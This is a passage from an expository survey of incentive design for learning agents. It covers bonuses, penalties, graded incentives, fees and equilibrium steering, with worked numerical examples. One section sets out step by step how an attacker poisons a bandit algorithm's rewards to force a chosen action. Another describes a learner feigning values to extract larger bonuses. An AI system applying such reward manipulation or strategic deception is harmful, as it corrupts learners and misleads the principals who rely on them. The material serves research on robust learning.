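The gap stays constant only if the learner already knows its own values. The learner that Liu and Ratliff study acts on its running averages, so each new reward can change the gap. Suppose the student has copied four times, with an average reward of 0.7, and receives a reward of 1 the fifth time. His average for copying rises to 0.76, and the gap between copying and g rises from 0.3 to 0.36. If the teacher had already narrowed the gap to between 0.28 and 0.31, she could keep halving that range and never find the new gap.

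Liu and Ratliff therefore add a check to the binary search. Whenever the learner refuses an offer, the principal immediately repeats the last offer it accepted. If the learner refuses that too, the gap has moved out of the range, and the principal ends the search. The search takes at most about twice as long as it would without the check.

The learner's average reward for an action changes less the more often it has tried that action. After 99 rounds of copying with an average of 0.7, a reward of 1 would raise the average only to 0.703. But the averages of rarely tried actions can still change a lot, and one of those actions could be the learner's current favourite. The error in the estimated bonus therefore depends on the least-tried action, even if the principal ruled it out long ago. A standard elimination algorithm never goes back to a rejected action, so in this setting the principal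 could lose a fixed amount every round forever. Liu and Ratliff's principal instead keeps paying the learner to try the rejected actions a moderate number of times. Although she wants to reward only one action, she has to know about the rest because the learner compares the target with the best of them.

With these changes, the principal's regret is on the order of √(NT log(NT)), about the same as when the learner knows its values. But when one action is clearly the best, the regret of Scheid and colleagues' principal grows only as log T. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm can't match this because it keeps paying for bad actions, and they leave open whether any algorithm could.

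Learning is harder if the learner also sometimes picks actions at random, since a refusal may be one of those random choices. The principal repeats each search several times, so that at least one is probably free of random choices, and drops an action only if it loses most of its repeated tests. Her regret rises to the order of N^(1/3) T^(2/3). The earlier bound of Dogan and colleagues grew as T^(11/12), even though their learner picks its truly best action whenever it isn't exploring. For that easier learner, Liu and Ratliff reduce the rate to √T, up to logarithms. If no single reward can exceed 1, then over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret per round is 0.001 at a rate of √T, 0.01 at T^(2/3), and about 0.32 at T^(11/12).

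### When one bonus is not enough

Bonuses on several actions can help the principal get clearer information from the learner's choice. Scheid and colleagues need them in a second version of their model, where the available actions change every round and their values depend on shared features. If the principal offers a bonus on one action and the learner takes it, she knows that this action with its bonus beats the learner's favourite, but not which action the favourite was. So she offers a bonus of 3 on one action and slightly more on another. No two actions in the model differ in value by more than 2, so the learner has to pick one of these two, and the principal learns something about the difference between their values. Once she knows enough, she goes back to single bonuses.

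Steering itself may require several bonuses when learners differ and the principal can't tell them apart. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 1 and 0 to her. Half of the learners value them at 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and the other half at 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Without incentives, everyone takes the third action and she earns nothing.

| Incentives | First type takes | Second type takes | Principal's average earnings |
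|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on action 1 | Action 1 | Action 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 on action 1 | Action 1 | Action 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 on actions 1 and 2 | Action 1 | Action 2 | 0.8 |

The agent breaks ties in favor of an action with a bonus. The best single bonus earns the principal 0.4 per round, while two small bonuses earn her 0.8, because each type has its own cheap, useful action and a single bonus can use only one of them. Since shifting every reward by the same constant doesn't change the agent's choices, a penalty of 0.2 on action 3 alone would lead to the same choices as the two bonuses.

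Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, study how hard it is to learn incentives for such a mixture. Learners of K types arrive in an arbitrary order, and the principal sets her incentives without knowing the next learner's type. She knows what each of the N actions is worth to her. Her regret is measured against the best fixed incentive in hindsight, either among single bonuses or among all non-negative vectors. The table gives the paper's regret bounds without constants and, for single bonuses, without some logarithmic factors.

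| What the principal knows | Bonus on one action | Bonuses on any actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the types, which always pick their best action | Proportional to T | No result |
| How each type responds, but not who arrives next | The smaller of √(KT log N) and K√T | K√(T log(KT)) |
| Only that choice probabilities change smoothly with the incentives | N^(1/3) T^(2/3) | T^((N+1)/(N+2)) |

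The first row is probably less of a problem than it looks, because few real populations would be as finely balanced as the example in its proof. In that example, two types of agent switch actions at exactly the same bonus, somewhere between 0.70 and 0.71. The principal wants one type to switch and the other to stay. At exactly that bonus, both types are indifferent and break the tie the way she wants, so she earns at least 0.416 per round. With any other bonus on that action, she earns no more than 0.3. Binary search can get as close to the right bonus as she likes without hitting it, so the example rules out a general guarantee.

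In the second row, bonuses on several actions make learning only slightly harder. The principal can calculate in advance the exact bonuses at which each type switches actions, so she only has to compare a limited list of candidates. The bound for general incentives depends on the number of types and barely on the number of actions.

The designs differ most in the third row, where the principal has to test incentives on a grid. If each bonus can take ten sizes, there are 30 single bonuses to test for 3 actions and 100 for 10 actions. With bonuses on any actions, there are 1,000 combinations for 3 actions and 10 billion for 10. A finer grid comes closer to the best incentive but takes longer to search, and the best compromise gives the regret exponent (N+1)/(N+2), which is 4/5 for 3 actions and 11/12 for 10. Ignoring constants, regret per round falls to 0.1 after 100,000 rounds with 3 actions,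 but only after a trillion with 10. With single bonuses, it takes about 3,000 rounds to reach the same level for 3 actions and 10,000 for 10.

These figures don't show that single bonuses are better. Liu, Maiti and colleagues prove no lower bound for general incentives, so a better algorithm might learn them much faster. They already have a method that refines the grid only where incentives look promising, and it does better when few incentives are close to the best. The two columns also use different benchmarks. In the three-action example, the best general incentive earns 0.4 more per round than the best single bonus. After a million rounds, the bound for three actions implies an average loss to learning of about 0.06 per round, small compared with that gain. With ten actions, the loss would be about 0.32, which would cancel most of a gain of that size.

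Knowing the possible types doesn't always make the problem easy either. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) considers a principal who must lead a learner through several states to a goal, as cheaply as possible in the worst case. She knows what each type wants but not which type she has. If she must fix her offers in advance, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is true whether she may reward one action in each state or several. The problem becomes easy if one type always demands the largest incentive, because she can then plan for that type alone. The types in the three-action example don't meet this condition, because the first demands more for action 2 and the second demands more for action 1.

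### Paying every action what it is worth

A principal does not need to estimate the learner's values, which only the learner can see, if she pays for each action exactly what it is worth to her. Under these *graded incentives*, the learner picks the action with the largest vᵢ + wᵢ, which is the action with the largest joint value.

Liu and Ratliff use this idea to test whether an action deserves further attention. For each remaining action, their principal pays what she currently thinks it is worth, plus 1 to keep the learner from choosing rejected actions. She adds a small extra margin for the action being tested. If the learner still picks something else, she can conclude that the tested action has a lower joint value and drop it, without ever learning the learner's values.

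Graded incentives are also useful when the principal's choice of target turns out to be wrong. Suppose the student discovers, perhaps through an occasional random choice, that handing the work in unchecked is worth 0.7 to him instead of 0.5. This raises its joint value to 1.5, above the 1.4 for g. The last column of the table shows the graded incentives after the teacher subtracts 0.7 from each.

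| Action | Student's own value | Joint value | Student's total with a bonus of 0.4 on g | Student's total with graded incentives minus 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| n | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| h | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1.0 |

The student keeps checking his answers when the bonus is on g, but he switches to n under graded incentives, and the teacher doesn't need to know why.

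The subtraction is there because graded incentives are very expensive on their own. If the teacher pays 0.8 for something worth 0.8 to her, she has nothing left. The economists' remedy is to charge the same fee F whatever the learner does, so that the incentive on action i becomes wᵢ − F. The fee doesn't affect how the actions compare, and the principal now keeps

wᵢ − (wᵢ − F) = F

in every case. Economists call this selling the project to the agent, because the agent pays a fixed price and then owns everything the project produces. With a fee of 0.7, the teacher earns as much as she would have earned from g with the smallest sufficient bonus. The student ends up with 0.8, which is 0.1 more than he would get by copying without the scheme. He keeps the whole gain from his discovery, so he has a reason to look for more.

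The remedy needs negative incentives because the learner has to pay whenever it takes an action worth less than the fee. In the example, the student pays 1.7 when he copies. If the teacher may never charge him, the fee can be at most −1, the worth of the worst action. She would then have to pay 2 for g, 1.8 for n and nothing for h, and she would lose 1 every round.

She could instead subtract the fee and replace every negative result with zero. With a fee of 0.7, this gives bonuses of 0.3 on g and 0.1 on n, and nothing on h. The student still picks n, and the teacher still keeps 0.7. This version works as long as the fee is no larger than the largest joint value minus the learner's largest own value. That difference is the most that Scheid and colleagues' principal could earn with perfect knowledge. With a larger fee, this version can fail badly. If n had stayed at 0.5 and the fee were 0.8,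 g would be worth 0.6 to the student, so he would copy, which is worth 0.7 to him. If copying still carried its full penalty, he would choose g, provided he couldn't leave.

The principal therefore has to learn only one number about the learner, the right fee, instead of one for each action. But she has to know what every action is worth to her. Suppose the teacher thinks n is worth 0.8 when it is really worth 0.5. The true joint value of n is then 1.2, less than that of g, but the student picks n anyway because she pays him as if it were worth 0.8. She keeps 0.4 instead of 0.7. With a bonus on g alone, her mistake about n would have done no harm.

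The principal can also keep some of the value by paying the learner only a share of it. In *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (2025), the agent receives a fraction of the principal's reward and bears the cost of its action. The principal needs no fee, but the learner gives her interests too little weight. Suppose the teacher pays the student 40% of what each action is worth to her, and he has his original values. Then g is worth 0.8 to him and n is worth 0.82, so he picks n, although g has the larger joint value.

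### Which incentives reveal preferences

The principal learns almost nothing from a bonus that is sure to work. If the student accepts a bonus of 1, the teacher knows only that the gap is at most 1, which she already knew. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes this precise for actions that are amounts, such as how much electricity to use. Each agent chooses a number within a fixed range, and a planner pays or charges a rate per unit, so a single rate puts an incentive on every possible action.

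If the agent's response lies strictly inside the range, the planner can infer something about the agent's costs, because a slightly different rate would have produced a slightly different response. If the rate pushes the agent to the end of the range, a stronger rate would have produced the same response, so the planner cannot use the observation to estimate those costs. The planner can tell from the response alone which case applies.

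The principal doesn't have to know in advance which rates are informative. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that random rates centred on zero, so that payments and charges are equally likely, reveal the agents' preferences in the long run, even though some of those rates are wasted. Their algorithm uses random rates whenever its estimates are too uncertain, and otherwise bases the rate on those estimates. Regret here is the total squared distance from the desired behaviour and doesn't count payments. It grows at best as t^(2/3) log t after t rounds. Simulations matched this growth, but when the random rates were small, average regret barely fell during the simulated period, so very small rates can be nearly as uninformative as extreme ones.

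*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) extends the approach to games in which the agents affect one another. It proves that, under a convexity condition, a constant plus a rate on each agent's own action is enough to bring about the desired behaviour. No other convex incentive that depends only on the agent's own action does better. The planner therefore doesn't need to set a separate incentive for every amount an agent might choose.

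All these methods assume that the learner chooses honestly. A learner that understands how the principal sets her bonuses could pretend to have different values. In an example from Dogan and colleagues, a learner values four actions at 0, 4, 3 and 6, and the principal values them at 1, 8, 7 and 2. An honest learner takes the second action for a bonus of 2.1, which leaves the principal with 5.9. A learner that behaves as if the fourth action were worth 7.8 gets a bonus of 3.9 for taking the second action, which leaves her with 4.1. By pretending to prefer the first action, which she values least, it could leave her with little more than 1. She cannot detect this from its choices, because they are consistent with the values it pretends to have.

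Such deception requires the learner to know a great deal about the principal, and it makes sense only if the two deal with each other repeatedly. Scheid and colleagues note that a learner who deals with the principal just once has no reason to turn down an offer it likes. Graded incentives with a fixed fee also remove the motive to deceive, because nothing the learner does can change the terms. The motive returns if the principal raises the fee when she sees the learner doing well.

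## What rewards and penalties cost, and who pays

A principal looks for the smallest sufficient bonus because she has to pay it every time it works. A penalty instead costs her something when it fails. Schelling (1980) draws this distinction between promises and threats in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* define a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the other side complies, and a threat as a pledge to impose costs if it doesn't.

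A learner has to try different actions, so even a good threat will sometimes fail to deter it. The cost of these failures depends on how often they happen, which the learner's regret limits.

### The bill for 10,000 rounds

The student from the earlier example values checking his answers (g) at 0.4, handing the work in unchecked (n) at 0.5 and copying (h) at 0.7. Suppose he learns by trial and error, and his regret, counting the incentives as part of his reward, is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds.

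With a bonus of 0.4 on g, his totals are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. He loses at least 0.1 each time he picks another action, so he can do this at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 times. He therefore picks g at least 9,000 times, and the teacher gives out at least 9,000 × 0.4 = 3,600 in bonuses.

The teacher can get the same margin with penalties of 0.2 on n and 0.4 on h, which make the totals 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The learner again deviates at most 1,000 times, but now only those deviations change his reward. Each changes it by at most 0.4, so the changes add up to at most 400.

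The gap between the total bonus and the total penalties widens with time. Suppose the agent's regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, or 1,000 after a million rounds. He then deviates at most 10,000 times, so the bonus costs at least 396,000, while the penalties total at most 4,000.

A principal who can choose the size of the incentive also faces opposite pressures under the two designs. In the table, only g receives the bonus, and the penalties are just large enough to put both other actions below g by the stated margin.

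| Margin | Most deviations in 10,000 rounds | Bonus payments, at least | Penalties imposed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 4,750 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 7,840 | 160 |

Larger bonuses and larger penalties both increase obedience, but larger bonuses raise the total cost while larger penalties lower it. The table makes large penalties look somewhat better than they are, because it holds regret at 100 throughout, while the regret guarantees of many algorithms get worse as the range of possible rewards grows. A margin of 0.01 would be enough to break a tie for a student who already knows his preferences, but it would guarantee nothing from one who is still learning, since he could deviate in all 10,000 rounds without exceeding his regret limit.

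### What counts as a cost

These totals count only changes to the rewards of actions the student actually takes. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) counts the same way in games with several learners, where the total also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It mentions an alternative that counts every change the designer proposes, whether or not any learner encounters it. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a third rule, from work by Lykouris and colleagues, which counts only the largest change to any action in each round.

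| Rule for counting | Bonus of 0.4 on g | Penalties of 0.2 on n and 0.4 on h |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the actions taken | 3,600 to 4,000 | At most 400 |
| All changes proposed | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Largest change proposed | 4,000 | 4,000 |

So the advantage of penalties depends on the rule. The first rule suits a teacher who punishes by taking away marks, since she gives up nothing by threatening a punishment she never has to use. The second is more accurate if she has to prepare each punishment in advance. For example, a school that threatens detention for copying must keep a member of staff free in the afternoons, even if nobody copies.

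Penalties also differ in who gains or loses from them. A fine transfers money to the principal. Lost marks hurt the student and benefit nobody. A detention may burden the teacher as much as the student. Suppose the student deviates exactly 1,000 times, always by copying. The teacher values g at 1 and copying at −1, so before any payments she gets 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000.

| Design | Teacher gets | Student gets | Together |
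|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 4,400 | 7,900 | 12,300 |
| Penalties as fines | 8,400 | 3,900 | 12,300 |
| Penalties as pure loss | 8,000 | 3,900 | 11,900 |
| Penalties that cost the teacher the same amount | 7,600 | 3,900 | 11,500 |

If the teacher left the student alone, the student would get 7,000 and the teacher would get −10,000. All four designs leave the teacher much better off, and the choice between them mostly determines who gets the gain. The bonus and the fines produce the same total but divide it very differently. The other penalties waste little because the student rarely incurs them.

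Fines can also make the principal prefer disobedience. The teacher values unchecked work at 0.8. If she also collects a fine of 0.2 for it, she does just as well as when the student checks his answers. If the fine is 0.3, she prefers that he not check them.

### Lowering a bandit learner's rewards

The strongest results on the cost of penalties come from computer security. Jun and colleagues study an attacker who sees each action a bandit algorithm takes and the reward it earns, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose a particular inferior action almost always, and tries to keep the total size of the changes small. The algorithm gets no indication that the rewards have been changed.

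An attacker who knew every action's average reward could subtract enough from the rewards of each better action to bring its average just below the target's. The target would then have the highest average reward. Many standard algorithms have regret that grows only as log T, where T is the number of rounds, so they would choose each of the other actions only about log T times. The attacker changes nothing when the algorithm picks the target, so the total amount subtracted also grows as log T, which only doubles between 10,000 rounds and 100 million.

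In a footnote, Jun and colleagues consider raising the target's reward instead. A successful attack makes the learner choose the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to add reward nearly every time, and the total added would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

A real attacker usually doesn't know the actions' average rewards. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every action except the target works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between another action's average reward and the target's. A very large amount would be safe, but more than most of the actions need.

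Jun and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker learn alongside the algorithm. Whenever the algorithm takes an action other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that action's running average below the target's, by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the averages. The margin shrinks as the algorithm tries the target more often. The attacker never changes the target's rewards, so they reflect its true value.

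One of the attacked algorithms usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, but occasionally picks at random. With high probability, the attack makes it choose the target action in every round that isn't random. If the chance of a random choice in round t is proportional to 1/t, the number of random choices over T rounds grows as log T, and so does the cost of the attack.

They tested this in a simulation with two actions, whose average rewards were 0.1 and 0. Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm chose the worse action 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack. They also attacked UCB ("upper confidence bound"), an algorithm that adds a bonus to its estimates for actions it has rarely tried. Over ten million rounds, it chose the target action in all but two rounds under attack and in 156 rounds without the attack.

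Most of the cost of attacking UCB came near the beginning. A few large reductions lowered the better action's average reward so much that the algorithm avoided it for a long time. Larger reductions also lowered the total cost, just as larger penalties do in the student's case. If the attacker knows the number of rounds, T, in advance, the cost can grow as slowly as the square root of log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) presents an attack that achieves this rate without knowing T and proves the first lower bound on the cost of such attacks.

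Schelling, writing about nuclear strategy, describes a similar pattern in threats between people. Waiting may be enough to deter someone from starting something, but to make him stop what he is already doing, the threatener often has to start the punishment and keep it up until he gives in. The student is already copying, so most of the teacher's penalties will come early. Schelling also warns that too large a threat can defeat its own purpose when the punishment begins at once and hurts both sides, but this doesn't apply to the bandit attacks.

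Later work extends the attacks to other learners. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020), an action's value depends on features of the situation, such as who is visiting a website. The attacker lowers the rewards of all actions except the target to the minimum, and the total cost still grows more slowly than T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that such an attack can mislead any no-regret bandit algorithm, even when the attacker doesn't know which one the learner uses. It also proves that no attacker without that knowledge can do this with a slower-growing cost.

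Not all of this applies to a teacher or an employer. The attacked algorithm can't quit, and it treats the altered reward as the real one. Jun and colleagues also let the attacker lower a reward by any amount, and they note that bounded rewards would need a new analysis. A teacher whose harshest penalty is 0.2 can't close a gap of 0.3 with penalties alone, however long she uses them.

### A learner who can leave

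The teacher gives up little when she uses penalties, partly because the loss falls on the student. He got 0.7 a round before she intervened and now gets 0.4. If he can move to another class and copy there without being penalized, he will.

Economists use the term *participation constraint* for the requirement that the learner be at least as well off as he would be elsewhere. To meet it, the teacher could keep the penalties and pay the student 0.3 per round whatever he does, plus a tiny amount to make staying worthwhile. Leaving out that tiny amount, the penalties and flat payment together give him 0.3 on g, 0.1 on n and −0.1 on h, which brings his totals to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. This costs the teacher between 2,600 and 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, if she keeps the fines. The bonus on g alone costs between 3,600 and 4,000, so penalties still save her money, but far less than before, because most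 of the original saving came from making the student worse off than if she had left him alone.

The remaining 0.1 or so per round comes from the small charge for copying. Limited liability would rule that charge out. Copying would then be worth at least 0.7 to the student, so a margin of 0.1 would require a total of 0.8 on g. He would get 0.1 more per round than he needs to stay, a surplus economists call a *rent*.

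The rent can be much larger when the principal can't see the action and has to pay by results. Suppose studying costs a student 0.3 and raises his chance of passing a test from 60% to 90%. The teacher sees only whether he passes, so she pays him w for a pass and nothing for a failure. Studying raises his expected pay by 0.3w, so w must be at least 1 to cover his cost. At w = 1, he receives 0.9 on average, which leaves him a rent of 0.6 after the cost of studying.

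If she could fine him, she could pay 0.4 for a pass and charge 0.6 for a failure. The difference is still 1, so he still has just enough reason to study. But his average pay falls to

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3,

which exactly covers his effort. Both schemes produce the same behaviour, since one is the other minus 0.6. The rent is the price of not being allowed to subtract.

This expense can lead the principal to give up on encouraging good behaviour. Suppose a pass is worth V to the teacher. Studying creates more value than it costs when 0.3V exceeds 0.3, which means V is above 1. Without fines, the teacher gains 0.3V from the student's studying but pays him 0.9 for it, so she will encourage it only if V is above 3. When V is between 1 and 3, a ban on fines protects the student from penalties but also prevents worthwhile studying.

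The example also qualifies Schelling's rule. One in ten students who study will fail anyway and pay the fine. When the principal sees only noisy results, she has to carry out some of her threats even when everyone does what she asked.

Innes (1990), in *Limited Liability and Incentive Contracting with Ex-ante Action Choices*, derives the best contract for an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money and can't be made to pay out more than the firm earns. Under standard assumptions, the entrepreneur keeps everything if profits exceed a set level and nothing otherwise. Like a target-only bonus, this contract concentrates the reward on the results that are the best evidence of effort. But it also gives the entrepreneur a reason to inflate profits that are just below that level. Innes shows that if the payment to the investor may never fall as profits rise, the best contract is ordinary debt.

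### One threat for many people

The cost of each design also depends on how many people have to comply. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) analyses groups that reward members who contribute to a common cause or punish those who don't. Rewards work well for motivating a few people, while punishments work well for getting everyone to cooperate.

The reason is mostly the number of people who must be rewarded or punished. In a later article, Oliver gives the example of an arts fund that needs contributions from only 5% of the population. In a town of 1,000 people, the fund could reward the 50 contributors or punish the other 950. If it needed everyone to contribute, it would have to reward all 1,000 people or, if the threat of punishment worked, punish nobody.

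Each extra contributor needs another reward, so organisers who use rewards have reason to prefer a few large contributors to many small ones. Oliver finds that rewards push collective action towards smaller, more "elite" groups, unless many people can share the reward at no extra cost, such as a concert for all the donors. Groups tend to use punishments unevenly and in cycles, and the hostility punishments cause can disrupt the cooperation they were meant to enforce.

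A group may therefore do best to start with rewards and later switch to penalties. In *How 'First Carrot, Then Stick' Incentives Promote Cooperation*, Sasaki, Chen and colleagues model an institution that divides a limited budget equally, either among cooperators as rewards or among defectors as penalties. Suppose the budget is 10 and the population is 100. With 10 cooperators, the institution can reward each of them with 1 or penalise each of the 90 defectors by only 0.11. With 90 cooperators, the reward falls to 0.11 each and the penalty rises to 1. In this example, it makes sense to switch when half the population cooperates. Sasaki and colleagues find that switching at a threshold establishes full cooperation and maintains it at lower cost.

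A principal who threatens a punishment but doesn't have to carry it out can still use it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) argue in *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* that she can therefore threaten many people with the same punishment, whereas a reward is gone once somebody has earned it.

Suppose a teacher has 30 students who all like to copy, and time for only one detention, which lowers a student's payoff by 0.4. If everybody copies and she picks a culprit at random, each student expects to lose only about 0.013, which deters nobody. Instead, she can announce an ordered list of the students and promise to detain whichever copier is highest on it. The student at the top would be certain to get the detention if he copied, so he stops. The second student can see this and knows that he would now be the one detained, so he stops too. The same reasoning applies down the list,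 so one detention deters all 30 students and nobody has to serve it. A single bonus could not do the same, because 30 honest students would expect 30 bonuses.

The trick depends on the students reasoning about one another. If they only learn by trial, the second student can copy safely as long as the first still copies now and then, so each student on the list learns to stop only after the one before has stopped.

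### How people respond

The calculations so far treat a loss of 0.4 and a missed gain of 0.4 as equivalent, and they assume that the principal does what she announced. Both assumptions may not hold with people. *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2002) tested rewards and punishments separately and together in a laboratory game.

In each round, a proposer divided $2.40 between himself and a responder, who had to receive at least 40 cents. Depending on the version of the game, the responder could then only raise the proposer's earnings, only lower them, do either, or do neither. Each cent the responder spent changed the proposer's earnings by 5 cents. Andreoni and colleagues told subjects in the version with both options that they would make ten decisions, each with a different, anonymous partner.

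A proposer who offers 120 cents instead of 40 gives up 80 cents. A responder could spend 16 cents on a reward that makes up for this loss, or threaten to spend 16 cents to take 80 cents from anyone who offers the minimum. But a responder who cares only about money would not pay for either, because the proposer has already moved and the two will never meet again.

Many responders were still willing to pay for both rewards and punishments. Rewards alone had little effect on how generous proposers were, and punishments alone had some. Together they had a large effect, much larger than their separate effects would suggest. How much responders were willing to spend on rewards also depended on whether they could punish.

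A difference between promises and threats may explain part of this. After a generous offer, a responder has to spend money to keep an implied promise, and can save it by doing nothing. After a stingy offer, the responder is angry and has less to lose. Proposers who expect this would take the threat more seriously than the promise. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain how well the two worked together.

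The weak effect of rewards is also not typical. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange combined 187 estimates from studies in which self-interest conflicted with the group's interest. On average, rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70, and the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that people respond only to punishment.

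People with both options may also use each of them less. Nikiforakis and Mitchell (2013), in *Mixing the carrots with the sticks*, studied third parties who had no stake in others' behaviour but could spend money to reward or punish it. They punished much less when they could also reward, and rewarded less when they could also punish. Many showed disapproval for free by withholding a reward, or approval by withholding a punishment. A principal can therefore penalise people at no cost by withholding a bonus they have come to expect.

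Being able to punish can also change how the principal uses rewards. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson ran experiments in which one player sent a wage to another, who then decided how much to cooperate in return. When the first player could publicly commit to a weak punishment, the second cooperated less than when no punishment was possible. A stronger punishment didn't help either if the first player couldn't commit to it publicly. There was little sign that people withheld cooperation out of spite. A major reason for the lower cooperation was that players who could punish sent lower wages, and the others responded to this smaller show of trust by cooperating less.

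## Steering several learners in one game

A principal who steers a single learner with a bonus has to pay it every time the learner does what she wants. When several learners affect one another's rewards, she can instead make one learner's bonus depend on what the others do. Such a bonus can produce the behaviour she wants without ever being paid, but only if the learners would keep up that behaviour on their own once they had all adopted it.

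Game theorists call such a combination, in which no player can gain by changing only his own action, a *Nash equilibrium*. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be much better than others. In the standard example, the *stag hunt*, two people each choose whether to hunt a stag or gather food, and catching the stag takes both of them. The table gives one player's payoffs in the version used in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2025).

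| | Other player hunts | Other player gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 | 0 |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |

The game is in equilibrium when both players hunt or when both gather, and both players prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt. Hunting is worthwhile only if the other player hunts at least two-thirds of the time, so learners who start by hunting half the time drift towards gathering.

### Bonuses that never fall due

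*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a principal who can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. She can only promise payments, which the players trust her to make. In the stag hunt, she could promise 3 to anyone who hunts while the other player gathers. Hunting is then better whatever the other player does, by 5 to 4 if he hunts and by 3 to 2 if he gathers. Both players hunt, so the principal pays nothing.

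Like a threat, this promise costs money only when it fails. It works by insuring each hunter against the other's absence.

The principal can also use such promises to choose between equilibria that favour different players. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two customers each pick a fast or a slow service provider. A customer who has a provider to himself gets 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. Sharing halves these payoffs. The principal wants the customers to use different providers. She promises the first customer 10 if both pick the fast one, and the second customer 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast provider is now always better for the first customer and the slow one always better for the second, so they pick different providers and she pays nothing.

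If the target isn't an equilibrium, she has to pay. Let z be the combination of actions she wants, and let Uᵢ be player i's payoff. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of z is the sum, over all players, of

(the most player i could get while the others play z) − (what he gets from z).

This difference is the player's temptation to deviate, and it is zero for every player exactly when z is an equilibrium. When everyone complies, the principal has to pay each player at least his temptation, or he would do better by deviating. She can promise any amount for cases where someone doesn't comply, because she doesn't expect to pay it. The cheapest non-negative scheme rewards only the target action, as in the single-learner theorems of Chen, Kung and colleagues, because a bonus on any other action would raise the bonus needed on the target.

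The principal may also accept any of several outcomes. *Game Implementation* (2022) considers targets that give each player a list of permitted actions. Such a target costs the principal nothing exactly when no player gains by choosing an action outside his list while the others stay within theirs. But for an arbitrary set of acceptable outcomes, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that finding the smallest payment needed is NP-hard.

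### From rational players to learners

These results assume that players recognise when one action is at least as good as another in every case, and sometimes better. Learners have to find this out, and if two actions give the same reward in practice, a no-regret learner may go on choosing either of them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, solve this problem by adding a small bonus that the principal pays every time. In a one-shot game, where each player makes a single choice per round, their payment to player i is

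pᵢ = dᵢ × (α + 1 − D).

Here dᵢ is 1 if player i takes his target action and 0 if he doesn't, and D is 1 if all the other players take theirs and 0 otherwise. A player who takes his target action therefore always gets the small bonus α. If anyone else deviates, he also gets 1 in compensation. A player who deviates gets nothing. (If players randomise, probabilities replace the zeros and ones.)

The proof assumes that the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, and has three steps.

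1. The target action beats every alternative by at least α. If the other players take their target actions, no alternative is better to begin with, because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus adds α. If someone deviates, an alternative could be better by at most 1, which the compensation covers.
2. Each deviation therefore adds at least α to a player's regret. If his regret is at most R, he deviates at most R/α times, and n players together deviate at most nR/α times.
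3. The principal pays each player α in nearly every round, and the extra 1 only when someone else deviates. Over T rounds, her average payment to each player is at most α + nR/(αT).

A larger α makes the players comply sooner but requires larger payments in every round. Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting α to √ε, where ε = 4nR/T. The factor of 4 accounts for the payments widening the range of possible rewards, which increases the regret. Both the average payment to each player and the distance from the target are then at most 2√ε.

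With two players, a million rounds and a regret of 1,000, ε is 0.008, α is about 0.09, and the bound is about 0.18. Since the distance counts each missed round twice, a bound of 0.18 means the players reach the target in at least 91% of rounds. If regret grows as √T, the bound falls only as T^(−1/4), so reducing it from 0.18 to 0.018 takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

In the stag hunt, the principal doesn't need the small bonus. After we divide the payoffs by 5 to fit the scale, hunting already beats gathering by 0.2 when the other player hunts, and the compensation makes it better by 0.6 when the other player gathers. The same argument with α = 0 shows that each player gathers in at most 1% of the million rounds and receives an average payment of at most 0.01. The small bonus matters when a player is nearly indifferent at the equilibrium.

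The formula also contains none of the players' rewards, so the principal needs to know only the range of those rewards and that the target is an equilibrium.

However, the principal can't promise to spend no more than a fixed total. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two players who can coordinate on A or on B, when the principal wants B. The players choose A whenever it remains an equilibrium under her offers. To prevent that, she must promise more than 0.5 for some combination of actions, and the players then choose one that pays them more than 0.5. With a total budget of 100, she can do this fewer than 200 times, after which they choose A forever. They still count as no-regret learners, because a fixed number of bad rounds adds only a fixed amount to their regret.

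These players seem designed to exhaust the budget, so steering ordinary learners is probably easier than the result suggests. Once two ordinary learners both hunt most of the time, they have good reason to keep hunting without payment.

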